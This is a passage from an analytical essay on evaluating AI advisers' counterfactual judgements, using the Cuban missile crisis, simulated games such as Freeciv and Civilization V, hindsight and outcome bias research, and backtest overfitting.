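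His point about shocks applies to crises too. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly because he feared an American invasion. A test that begins on 20 October 1962 treats the missiles as an outside event, so it gives an adviser no credit for earlier advice that would have eased that fear.

The Fed's decisions suit this approach because the bank adjusts one number many times, has agreed goals and publishes forecasts. Few strategic decisions share these features, although releasing oil from a national reserve might be close enough. For example, there is no record of hundreds of slightly larger and smaller air strikes on Cuba from which to estimate the effect of one.

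### Facts that came out anyway

An organisation can still check some of an adviser's assumptions about an option it didn't try. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking forecasters about a proxy, which is something that bears on an option's consequences and that people can observe whichever option the organisation takes. The organisation can then score every forecast and still choose the option it thinks best.

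Archives contain many such proxies for the missile crisis. A tester could ask an adviser on 20 October for the probabilities that the Soviets would have short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba by the end of the month and that they had more than 40,000 troops there. Both were true, whether Kennedy chose the blockade or was still deciding. An adviser who gave the nuclear weapons a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave them 60% gets 0.16. The difference matters when judging the air strike, because an invasion would probably have followed it.

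These questions have to be about facts that the decision could not change. They also leave out the hardest part of the forecast, how Khrushchev would have responded to the bombing. A tester has to judge that part using the graders' estimates or a simulation in which somebody can order the strike.

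## Simulated histories that can be run more than once

In a computer simulation of the Cuban missile crisis, a tester can order the air strike that Kennedy rejected. The tester saves the simulation at the moment of decision, runs it forward with a blockade, then returns to the saved copy and runs it with a strike instead. With both outcomes recorded, the tester can check a claim about the option not taken. However, the answer holds for the simulation and may not hold for the real crisis.

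### Intelligence analysts and Civilization V

When intelligence agencies review a failure, they often conclude that their analysts would have been right if they had double-checked an assumption or considered more explanations. These conclusions are counterfactuals, and agencies turn them into lessons for new analysts. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little evidence that the usual lessons were the right ones. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used FOCUS to try to measure and improve the accuracy of counterfactual claims. Hundreds of people predicted how a simulated history would have differed if somebody in it had acted differently on a given date.

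Philip Tetlock, who worked on FOCUS, described the method in a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. Computer-controlled civilisations played the strategy game Civilization V. Forecasters read a report on how one game had gone and estimated what would have happened if something had been different at, say, turn 100. They could not rerun the game, use machine learning or look at the game's code, so they had to work from the record as a real analyst does, although they could see the whole board and a real analyst cannot.

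Tetlock's early impression was that some people who knew the game very well did not forecast accurately, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. His interviewer suggested that good players may have a trained instinct for the best move but not for the moves they never seriously consider. If so, advisers chosen for their record of good decisions may be unreliable when asked about the alternatives.

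The published results are very limited. IARPA writes that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but it gives no accuracy figures, and its programme page refers readers to Google Scholar for publications. No paper with the programme's main results appears to be public, which is disappointing given that a single contract, announced by Charles River Analytics in *The “What If” Continuum*, was worth $4.5 million. Tetlock's impression is therefore some of the best evidence available, though he gave it while the research was still going on.

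### Carrying out the advice

Another American programme, Ground Truth, did publish findings, and it tested recommendations as well as forecasts. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had four teams build simulated societies with hidden rules, including one threatened by a hurricane and one in civil conflict. Research teams that did not know the rules collected data, worked out what caused what, and predicted what would happen next. They then recommended policies to achieve a stated aim, such as fewer casualties. The builders applied those policies in the simulation and measured the results.

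This avoids most of the trouble with grading advice on Kennedy's decision, because the aim is explicit and somebody follows the advice. But the research teams found the simulated societies hard to understand. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022) report in *Does big data serve policy?* that familiar labels misled them into expecting things in the simulation to work like their real namesakes, which they often didn't. Tetlock gave a similar warning about FOCUS in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, saying that the Incas and the Swedes go to war in Civilization V by the game's own logic. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about real republics and wars, so they could easily make the same mistake.

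### Three kinds of question about one game

In June 2026, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger) applied the idea to language models, using Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Each model read a report on a game at turn 60, with figures on every civilisation, including its cities, money and technology, and forecast what would happen by turns 90 to 270. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so their mistakes about later turns did not come from misreading the report.

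The design allows for three kinds of question. The table illustrates them with Komi, a civilisation in one of the games.

| Kind of question | Example | How the tester finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Will Komi have more than 25 cities at turn 240? | Play on from turn 60 |
| Observed condition | Will it, if Komi becomes a republic on its own? | Look at the games in which it did |
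| Imposed change | Will it, if someone makes Komi a republic at turn 60? | Edit the saved game and play on |

Questions about observed conditions and questions about imposed changes can have different answers, for the same reason that seeing a leader choose a strike differs from imposing one. For example, a civilisation that becomes a republic on its own may already be ahead in technology. The June study tested unconditional questions and imposed changes, and left observed conditions for later.

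Lee and colleagues tried two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The gold was a large gift, since the richest civilisation in the paper's sample game had 455 at turn 60. For each of nine models, they compared an ordinary forecast with one made after the model had learned of the change, and checked both against the changed game. Knowing about the change helped every model on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. That is encouraging, but the ordinary forecast was easy to beat because it was about a game in which nobody had intervened.

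A model might also change its forecasts just because a question contains the word "if". To check this, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine, a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, against 0.169 with no condition at all (lower is better). With the real condition, a switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. So the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the wording. But 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The scores don't show whether the model misjudged what a change of government does or the changed game was much harder to forecast.

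### Why one rerun is not enough

In the June study, the answer to each question came from a single continuation of the game. Chance affects what happens in Freeciv, so another continuation from the same turn could have given a different answer.

Suppose an air strike gets rid of the missiles in 70% of a simulation's runs. One adviser forecasts 70% and another forecasts 100%. If the tester runs the strike only once, there is a 70% chance that it works and the overconfident adviser scores better, getting a perfect 0 while the accurate one gets 0.09.

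Many runs solve this problem. The tester starts each one from the same saved state but with a different seed, the number that determines all the random events in a run. Let q be the share of runs in which the event happens and f the forecast. The average Brier score over all the runs is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the part due to chance, and it is the same for every adviser, however skilled. Subtracting it leaves (f − q)², the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. The accurate adviser now scores 0 and the overconfident one 0.09.

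Repeated runs matter even more when comparing two options. If the strike succeeds in 70% of runs and the blockade in 50%, a tester who runs each once will see the strike do better 35% of the time, the blockade do better 15% of the time, and both succeed or both fail the other half of the time. With 1,000 runs of each, the measured success rates will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true ones, and the strike's advantage will be obvious.

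In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a much larger *ForecastBench-Sim* that works this way. They tested 24 models on a city-building game, an epidemic model and Freeciv, with 1,000 runs from each saved state. For Freeciv, that meant 8,000 continuations of eight games, which took about three hours on 27 machines.

Repeated runs also make it possible to score forecasts of rare events, which matter a lot in a nuclear crisis. The Brier score is poor at this. If the true chance of disaster is 4%, an adviser who says 0.1% is off by 0.0015 and one who says 8% is off by 0.0016, so the two look equally good. For rare events, Lee and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic penalty, measured in bits:

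q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

This gives the adviser who said 8% a penalty of about 0.02, and the one who all but dismissed the danger about 0.16.

The models, by contrast, overestimated the chance of rare events. For Freeciv events that happened in about 2% of runs on average, their mean forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Some overestimation was inevitable, because the team picked these questions for being rare and a forecaster can't know that in advance. Still, an adviser who regularly puts the chance of disaster at 20% when it is really 2% will talk leaders out of many sensible options.

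### Right direction, wrong size

The models were generally poor at forecasting Freeciv. On questions where the true probability was between 5% and 95%, all 24 did worse than always answering 50%. The team had spread these questions evenly across that range, which favors the constant answer, but no model beat a forecast based on how often similar events happened in the other games either. The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Five of the seven models given more room to reason improved, but none did as well as the constant 50%.

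The November study also included questions with an observed condition. After making a first forecast, the model received one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and forecast again. When the fact shifted the probability by more than five points, the models' forecasts moved in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But the size of the moves was so far off that, across all 400 cases, the second forecasts were on average no better than the first.

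CivWorldBench, the strategy-game test described at the start, found the same weakness with imposed changes. An adviser with this weakness knows that bombing Cuba makes war more likely, but not whether it raises the chance from 5% to 7% or from 5% to 50%, and the decision depends on the size of the increase.

The November study tested imposed changes only in the epidemic simulation. Models forecast how many people would catch a disease if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that gave complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated epidemics follow textbook rules and nobody in the simulation responds to a threat.

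Lee and colleagues point out that their scores also combine two skills, forecasting the epidemic and forecasting the vaccine's effect on it. For advice, the difference between the options matters most. Suppose a strike would succeed 60% of the time and a blockade 40%. An adviser who predicts 60% for the strike and 80% for the blockade gets a perfect score on the strike but recommends the blockade. A tester who has run both branches many times can catch this error by scoring the predicted difference. Here the adviser expected the strike to do 20 percentage points worse than the blockade, but it actually does 20 points better.

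### From Freeciv to Cuba

Some evidence suggests that models that are better at forecasting these games also tend to be better at forecasting real events. In June, Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' rankings on Freeciv with their rankings on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real events. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.63 for forecasts of turn 90 and 0.17 for turn 210. In the November version, the correlation was 0.37 with ForecastBench, 0.90 with a benchmark from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses prediction markets.

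The high figures may mostly reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to do better at everything. After adjusting for a general index of capability, the team could not distinguish any of the three November correlations from zero. In both settings, the models underestimated how high numbers could go. In Freeciv forecasts 150 turns ahead, the true figure exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, rather than the expected 25%. In forecasts 20 weeks ahead for real measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962, it did so 82% of the time.

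The real-world benchmarks score forecasts of what did happen, not counterfactuals, so a correlation with them is little evidence of how well an adviser would judge an air strike that nobody ordered. Testers can't check directly whether models that are good at judging imposed changes in Freeciv are also good at judging them in history, although randomised trials and chance events, such as assassins missing their targets, could supply a few real answers for comparison. The intervention study would also have to be much bigger. The June version covered only two changes and nine models, and Lee and colleagues describe it as a demonstration.

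Freeciv also leaves out much of what makes strategy hard. Its rules are fixed and its computer players follow a script, so they don't assess whether a blockade is a bluff or change course after private talks with an ambassador. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against such opponents may not carry over to adaptive, human-like ones. A tester could program a simulated missile crisis, but would first have to write a rule for how Khrushchev responds to bombing, which is what people disagree about. The results would depend on that rule, however many times the simulation was run.

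Lee and colleagues suggest that simulations in which language models play the characters could test whether a forecaster can predict behaviour under social pressure. Having a model play Khrushchev would give him more freedom, but a modern model has been trained on accounts of how the crisis ended. Knowledge of the outcome would leak into the simulation that produces the answers, where it would be harder to notice than in the adviser.

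Even a perfect simulation would be unfair to an adviser who sees only the dossier, because the runs start from everything in the saved world, including facts the dossier leaves out. A saved copy of Cuba on 20 October 1962 would contain the warheads for the Luna missiles, so the runs with an invasion would often turn nuclear, and an adviser who gave the odds that the dossier supported would lose points. A fair test would average the results from many worlds that all fit the dossier, some with the warheads and some without. But somebody would have to decide how many of those worlds should contain warheads, using only what Washington knew that afternoon.

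## Hindsight in the people and models who grade the advice

Anyone who knows that the Luna warheads were in Cuba will find it hard to judge how likely their presence seemed in Washington on 20 October 1962. Graders have this trouble with every old case. Even an adviser with no leaked knowledge of the outcome can get marks that depend on it, because the grader remembers how the crisis ended.

Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable once one knows it, from outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result gives no information about the decision's quality. In the Cuban missile crisis, a grader with hindsight bias thinks any sensible adviser would have seen that Khrushchev would give way. A grader with only outcome bias may accept that nobody could have known this, but still rates the blockade more highly because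 the Soviet Union removed its missiles.

### Four endings for one war

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a 150-word passage about a war few of them would know, the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. The sentence was false for three of those groups. The table shows the average estimates from one run, with 20 students in each group.

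| Outcome | Group that read no ending | Group that read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome was more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, if they had read that it happened.

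The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated that sentence 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.3 for students who read no ending and 4.1 for those who read of a Gurkha victory. Similarly, a grader of advice on the missile crisis who knows that the Soviets withdrew may give McNamara's points in the minutes of 20 October more weight than a reader in 1962 would have, and mark down an adviser who took General Taylor's points seriously.

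In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. The average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8. The third task is close to what a grader does when deciding what an adviser should have expected.

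Replications of the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When the team pooled all its comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT's database of replications lists another failed replication in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, but that result may come from the same data.

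Researchers have studied the bias with more than short passages about obscure events. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports that later studies found it in many settings, including medical diagnosis, court cases and the judging of patents. There is good evidence that the bias exists, but its size probably varies a lot with the task, so subtracting ten points from every grader's estimate would not reliably correct for it.

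### The same operation, with and without a death

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, fixed the probabilities to study outcome bias separately. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was a success.

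Baron and Hershey asked students to rate the decision itself and "the quality of thinking that went into it". They later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias. Four students were sure they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

Another of their experiments used gambles, so that students could also learn what the rejected option would have brought. In one, a man takes a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 15.1 when told the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when told it would have won. This is a concern for tests of advice because the second file of later evidence tells graders about the option not taken. Once they know about the warheads that an invasion of Cuba would have met, they may think better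 of the case for the blockade as it stood on 20 October, although the warheads played no part in that case.

People can even prefer the worse decision-maker. In the last experiment, students imagined a classmate betting for both of them on drawing a red card. For 58 of the 111 students, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to switch. The classmate switched either way, so the one who lost the first draw made a better choice than the one who won it. But after two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

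In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed, a large effect. Unlike the original students, most of these people thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes probably or definitely should not count, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 for success and 0.96 for failure. Testers therefore can't assume that graders will agree to ignore outcomes, or that those who agree will be able to do it.

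### When the outcome is evidence

Using an outcome to judge a decision is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that the decision-maker may have known things the judge does not. If all we know about an operation is that the patient died, we have some reason to suspect a mistake. We can also learn about the odds in similar cases from a result. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge can raise the estimate of their chances in future wars from two in four to three in five, but 50% was still the right forecast before the fifth war.

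Neither reason applies well to a grader who has the adviser's dossier and written reasoning, because the adviser is not supposed to have any other information about the case. An AI adviser may have useful knowledge from its training that it does not write down, but in an old case that knowledge may include the outcome. If a model makes an unexplained recommendation that fits the outcome unusually well, the grader should suspect leakage before crediting the model with insight.

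Even when an outcome is fair evidence, one case provides very little of it. Suppose good advisers' recommendations succeed 70% of the time and poor advisers' 50%, and a grader thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be either. After one success, the chance that the adviser is good rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. After seven successes in ten decisions, it is still only 69%. Only decisions in which the leader took the adviser's option count toward these totals.

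The Brier score also uses outcomes, but this is not outcome bias, because a tester who averages it over many forecasts does not have to call any single forecast wise or foolish. Outcome bias becomes a problem when a grader uses one outcome to mark the judgement behind one recommendation.

### Experts on the missile crisis

An experiment that Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow published in 2001 suggests that knowing how a case ended can mislead even specialists. They asked experts how likely a peaceful ending to the Cuban missile crisis had been as the crisis went on, and how likely the more violent endings had been. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, because every possible ending is one or the other, but the experts' answers added up to slightly more.

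The contradiction grew when the experts considered the violent endings separately, for example fighting that stayed in the Caribbean, fighting that spread, and the use of nuclear weapons. This "unpacking", as Tetlock and Lebow called it, raised the total probability the experts gave to violence, so the sums came to well over 100%. Thinking about each alternative in detail probably counteracts hindsight by reminding people of ways the crisis could have gone wrong, but it can also make them see too many.

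What experts thought possible also depended on their theories and their style of thinking. Those who believed that nuclear deterrence was reliable were less willing to accept that the crisis could easily have led to war. Experts who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions resisted such alternatives more strongly. More open-minded experts accepted more of them, but unpacking also made these experts contradict themselves more. Choosing only open-minded graders would therefore not solve the problem.

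Tetlock had found a related pattern in a 1998 paper on close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly took another course. Experts tended to reject a close call when it threatened their favourite explanation of the past. But when one of their own forecasts had failed, they tended to embrace close calls that made it look nearly right. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could say that the coup of August 1991 almost succeeded. Both defences were stronger among experts who disliked ambiguity. The second defence may sometimes be correct, since a good forecast can miss when something unlikely happens, but the selective use of close calls makes them suspicious.

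An expert panel is therefore a poor substitute for an answer key. Suppose a panel puts the chance of peace at 65%, which implies a 35% chance of violence. If the panel then judges several kinds of violence separately, its estimates for them may add up to 60%. An adviser who put the chance of violence at 40% seems sensible by the first figure and complacent by the second. The tester can scale the panel's estimates to add up to 100%, which gives 52% for peace and 48% for violence, but a different list of violent endings would have given a different result.

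Averaging more experts' answers does not remove bias if the wording of a question pushes them all in the same direction. A tester could split the panel at random and give the two halves opposite versions of each question, recruit people with opposing theories of deterrence, and report the whole range of answers instead of one number. If an adviser's forecast is within that range, the panel's answers are not a good reason to mark it wrong.

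### Keeping the ending from the graders

The most direct remedy is to use graders who don't know what happened. For a minor trade dispute from a newly opened archive, a tester could recruit diplomats who worked on another region. For the missile crisis this is nearly impossible, because anyone who knows enough about nuclear strategy to grade the advice also knows how the crisis ended. An adviser who knows the ending can also reveal it in the advice. Blind graders can't use the second file, so they can judge whether the case for an air strike was sound on 20 October but not what the strike would have led to.

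Graders can mark advice on a current decision as soon as it is written, before anyone knows the outcome. The tester can then lock the marks away until there is a result, which matters because people misremember their own judgements. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, these people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Early marking cannot be used for old decisions, though, and a tester who also wants to know the outcome may have to wait years.

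If the graders don't already know an old case, a tester can imitate early marking by handing out the material in stages. The graders mark the reasoning from the dossier and submit those marks before they see the ending and the second file. Putting separate boxes for reasoning and result on one form is much weaker, because the result influenced Baron and Hershey's students even though they were rating only the thinking. If the graders already know the ending, the tester can have one group mark the reasoning and another mark the result. This prevents a single impression from deciding both marks, but the first group still has hindsight.

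Warning graders about hindsight bias probably won't help. Fischhoff's review concludes that such warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people to reconstruct earlier perspectives might work. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a judgement. A test could require graders to write the best case for each option, using only the dossier, before they see the advice. This takes little effort and is worth trying, but knowing the outcome may influence which arguments graders think of.

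### Coherent advice

Graders can avoid the outcome altogether by checking whether the advice follows from the adviser's own forecasts and aims. Suppose an adviser values removing the missiles without war at 1, leaving them in place at 0.4 and war at 0, and gives these probabilities:

| Option | Missiles removed, no war | Missiles stay, no war | War | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.68 |
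| Air strike | 70% | 5% | 25% | 0.72 |

An option's expected value is the sum of each result's probability times its value. For the blockade it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.68. The strike scores higher by the adviser's own figures, so if the adviser recommends the blockade, something is wrong with its reasoning. But if it values leaving the missiles in place at 0.8 instead of 0.4, because war would be so much worse, the blockade scores 0.86 and the strike 0.74, so the blockade is the coherent choice.

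Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, turns this kind of check into a measurement, intended for situations where correct answers are scarce or results depend on luck. He assumes that the chance of choosing an option rises with its expected value. With two options whose expected values are A and B, the chance of choosing the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(A − B)))

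The number α measures how closely the choices follow expected value. When α is 0, the adviser chooses at random, and as α grows, it picks the better option more reliably. In the example, the adviser would recommend the strike about 88% of the time if α were 50, but only 60% of the time if α were 10.

The check needs no knowledge of how the crisis ended, and a computer can do most of it. Its main weakness is that an adviser can be coherent and badly wrong. For example, an adviser who is certain that the Soviets will never fight back can recommend bombing without contradicting itself. The check also works best when the adviser states its probabilities and values. Helzner found that with a realistic number of choices, the choices alone give a good estimate of α but little information about the beliefs and values behind them. He tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old,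 to test whether the measurement worked rather than which model decides better.

Coherence is therefore useful for rejecting bad advice, as is the historians' test of whether a plan's assumptions can all be true. But the tester needs someone else's estimates to judge whether the probabilities were reasonable. For recent questions, these could come from a stronger forecaster with the same evidence, as in BTF-2.

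### Rewarding graders for predicting each other

Nobody can find out what an air strike on Cuba would have caused, so the tester cannot reward graders for getting it right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a substitute called reciprocal scoring. An organiser picks forecasters with excellent records and randomly divides them into two teams. Each team predicts the median of the other team's estimates and scores better the closer it gets. The organiser can give the scores within days, even if the question will not resolve for decades or at all.

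Reciprocal scoring relies on forecasters expecting the other team to look for the truth. If they do, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the true answer as well as possible. Karger and colleagues warn that other strategies can also score well. The teams could secretly agree to say 50% every time, or both could settle for an obvious guess that takes no effort. The organiser needs rules that make this impractical. Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scores a silver standard, to be treated warily unless they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real events. They report that these scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy, at least over short periods.

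Hindsight bias is a serious problem for this method because both teams have it. Suppose the dossier supports a 30% chance that an air strike would have led to nuclear war, but knowing about the warheads pushes most people's estimate to 50%. A grader who resists hindsight and says 30% will miss the other team's median by 20 points, and so will score worse than a grader who gives in to the bias and says 50%.

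The tester could improve the incentive by keeping the outcome from one team of graders and scoring the other on how well it predicts the first team's answers. Graders who know the outcome would then score higher by correcting for it. This design adds a reward to Fischhoff's third experiment. The reward may not be enough, since *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research in which people struggled to set aside what they knew even when they had an incentive. The design also brings back the problem of finding experts on the Cuban missile crisis who don't know how it ended.

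### Models as graders

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply and, unlike a human expert, can start each one with no memory of the last. But it has learned from its training data how famous cases ended. If the adviser is a similar model, both may have learned from the same accounts of the crisis. The adviser could then use the outcome to pick out McNamara's argument, and the grader could give that argument extra marks because of the same outcome. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

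Research on models' judgements in other settings suggests that hindsight could distort how they grade advice. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility with language models. The effects were much larger than in people, though those models are now old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of AI judges, where a judge may overlook faulty reasoning and mark only whether the final result is correct. A grader with this bias could take "blockade" as the right answer for October 1962 and give a high mark to a poor argument for it.

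Nakayashiki's own experiment tested whether eleven current models learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. He invented 256 routine tasks, each with two tools, one of which had clearly been more reliable over hundreds of runs. In the key condition, a scripted agent chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse one 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead.

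Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. The estimated effect was about 4 percentage points when the record included a statement that failures were independent, and about 18 when it did not. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. In the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it was below 10 points. Telling the models to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome reduced the share of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that also let them answer that nothing needed to change reduced it to 3.1%. Writing a lesson differs from giving a grade, but in both tasks a model judges a decision after seeing its result. Better instructions seem to reduce the problem without eliminating it.

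Telling a model grader to disregard the ending may even backfire. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how far these details moved each answer from the one the model gave without them. With no instruction to ignore the details, GPT-4.1's answers moved by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. The average rose to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided if it had not known them. The instructions did reduce some of the favouritism between groups.

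The approach that worked let the model consult a copy of itself that had never seen the details. A tester can do the same with an obscure case by giving one session the dossier and the advice but not the outcome. This fails for the missile crisis, because the copy also learned the outcome in training. For a recent decision, the tester could use a grader whose training cutoff falls before the outcome. For 1962, such a grader would have to be a vintage model, and existing ones are far too weak to assess a strategic argument.

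Testers can at least measure how much endings influence a model grader by copying Fischhoff's design. They would write several possible endings for a little-known or invented dispute, then have the model grade the same advice many times with each ending and with none. If the advice averages 8 out of 10 when a blockade succeeds and 5 when it fails, the ending changes the score by three points, and a one-point difference between two advisers means very little. The test may underestimate the effect for a famous case, because the model was trained on thousands of pages explaining its outcome.

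## Whether skill on past cases predicts judgement about future ones

Governments no longer need advice on the Cuban missile crisis. They would test advisers on it to find out which ones to trust in the next crisis. The inference from old cases to new ones has four steps:

1. The adviser scored well on past cases because it is good at forecasting.
2. It will still be good at forecasting when the questions and the world have changed.
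3. An adviser that forecasts events well can also forecast what each option would cause.
4. An adviser that can forecast what each option would cause gives good advice.

The inference from past scores to good advice can be weak even if each of its four steps is mostly right. Suppose the correlation at each step is 0.7, which is high for anything to do with judgement, and that past scores are connected with good advice only through these steps. The correlation between past scores and good advice is then 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If scores follow a bell curve, a ministry that picks the higher-scoring of two advisers will get the better one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. The real connection may be stronger, because general ability probably helps with both old cases and new advice.

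### 888 trading algorithms

Investors often make a similar inference. Before risking money on a trading strategy, they usually test it on past prices, which is called a backtest. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of later results for each. People had written the algorithms on Quantopian, a website for building trading strategies.

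The usual measure of a trading strategy's success is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the strategy's average return by how much the return varies. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest, a trial run on past data, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16. The more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

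The backtests still contained some useful information. The swings in an algorithm's value and its largest fall predicted later performance better than its Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation in later performance. Similarly, how often an AI adviser recommends force, or how much its advice changes with the wording of a question, could help a ministry predict its future advice better than its average score would.

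Alpha Architect (2018), an investment firm, quotes a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. Performance fell by a median of 73% between the backtest, which used past data, and live use.

Markets are a harsh comparison, because other traders quickly exploit any pattern that makes money, and it then stops working. Diplomats adapt to each other too, but probably more slowly. But the main reason for the disappointing results, overfitting, applies to any test on past cases. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) explains that a computer can try thousands or even billions of versions of a strategy on the same past data and keep the best. The winning version fits the accidents of that period as well as its lasting patterns, and the accidents do not happen again.

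People who test AI advisers can overfit to past cases without noticing. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts on ten past decisions, each with one yes-or-no forecast, and no prompt does better than guessing. If the guesses are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one prompt gets nine or ten forecasts right. On the next ten decisions, that prompt will get about five right. Prompts for one model usually share many mistakes, so the true chance is lower, but the risk is still serious with so few cases.

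*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying fairly few versions of an investment strategy is enough to produce an impressive backtest. It also criticizes analysts for rarely reporting how many versions they tried, which leaves investors unable to tell how far to discount the result. Anyone testing advisers should report every model, prompt and dossier format they tried, and hold back some cases until they have chosen among them.

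### High scores without skill

Some past questions are easier than they look because testers choose ones whose answers are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 knows the answer is no. But a model can infer this from the date of the test, without any information about her death, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have recorded a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of shortcut.

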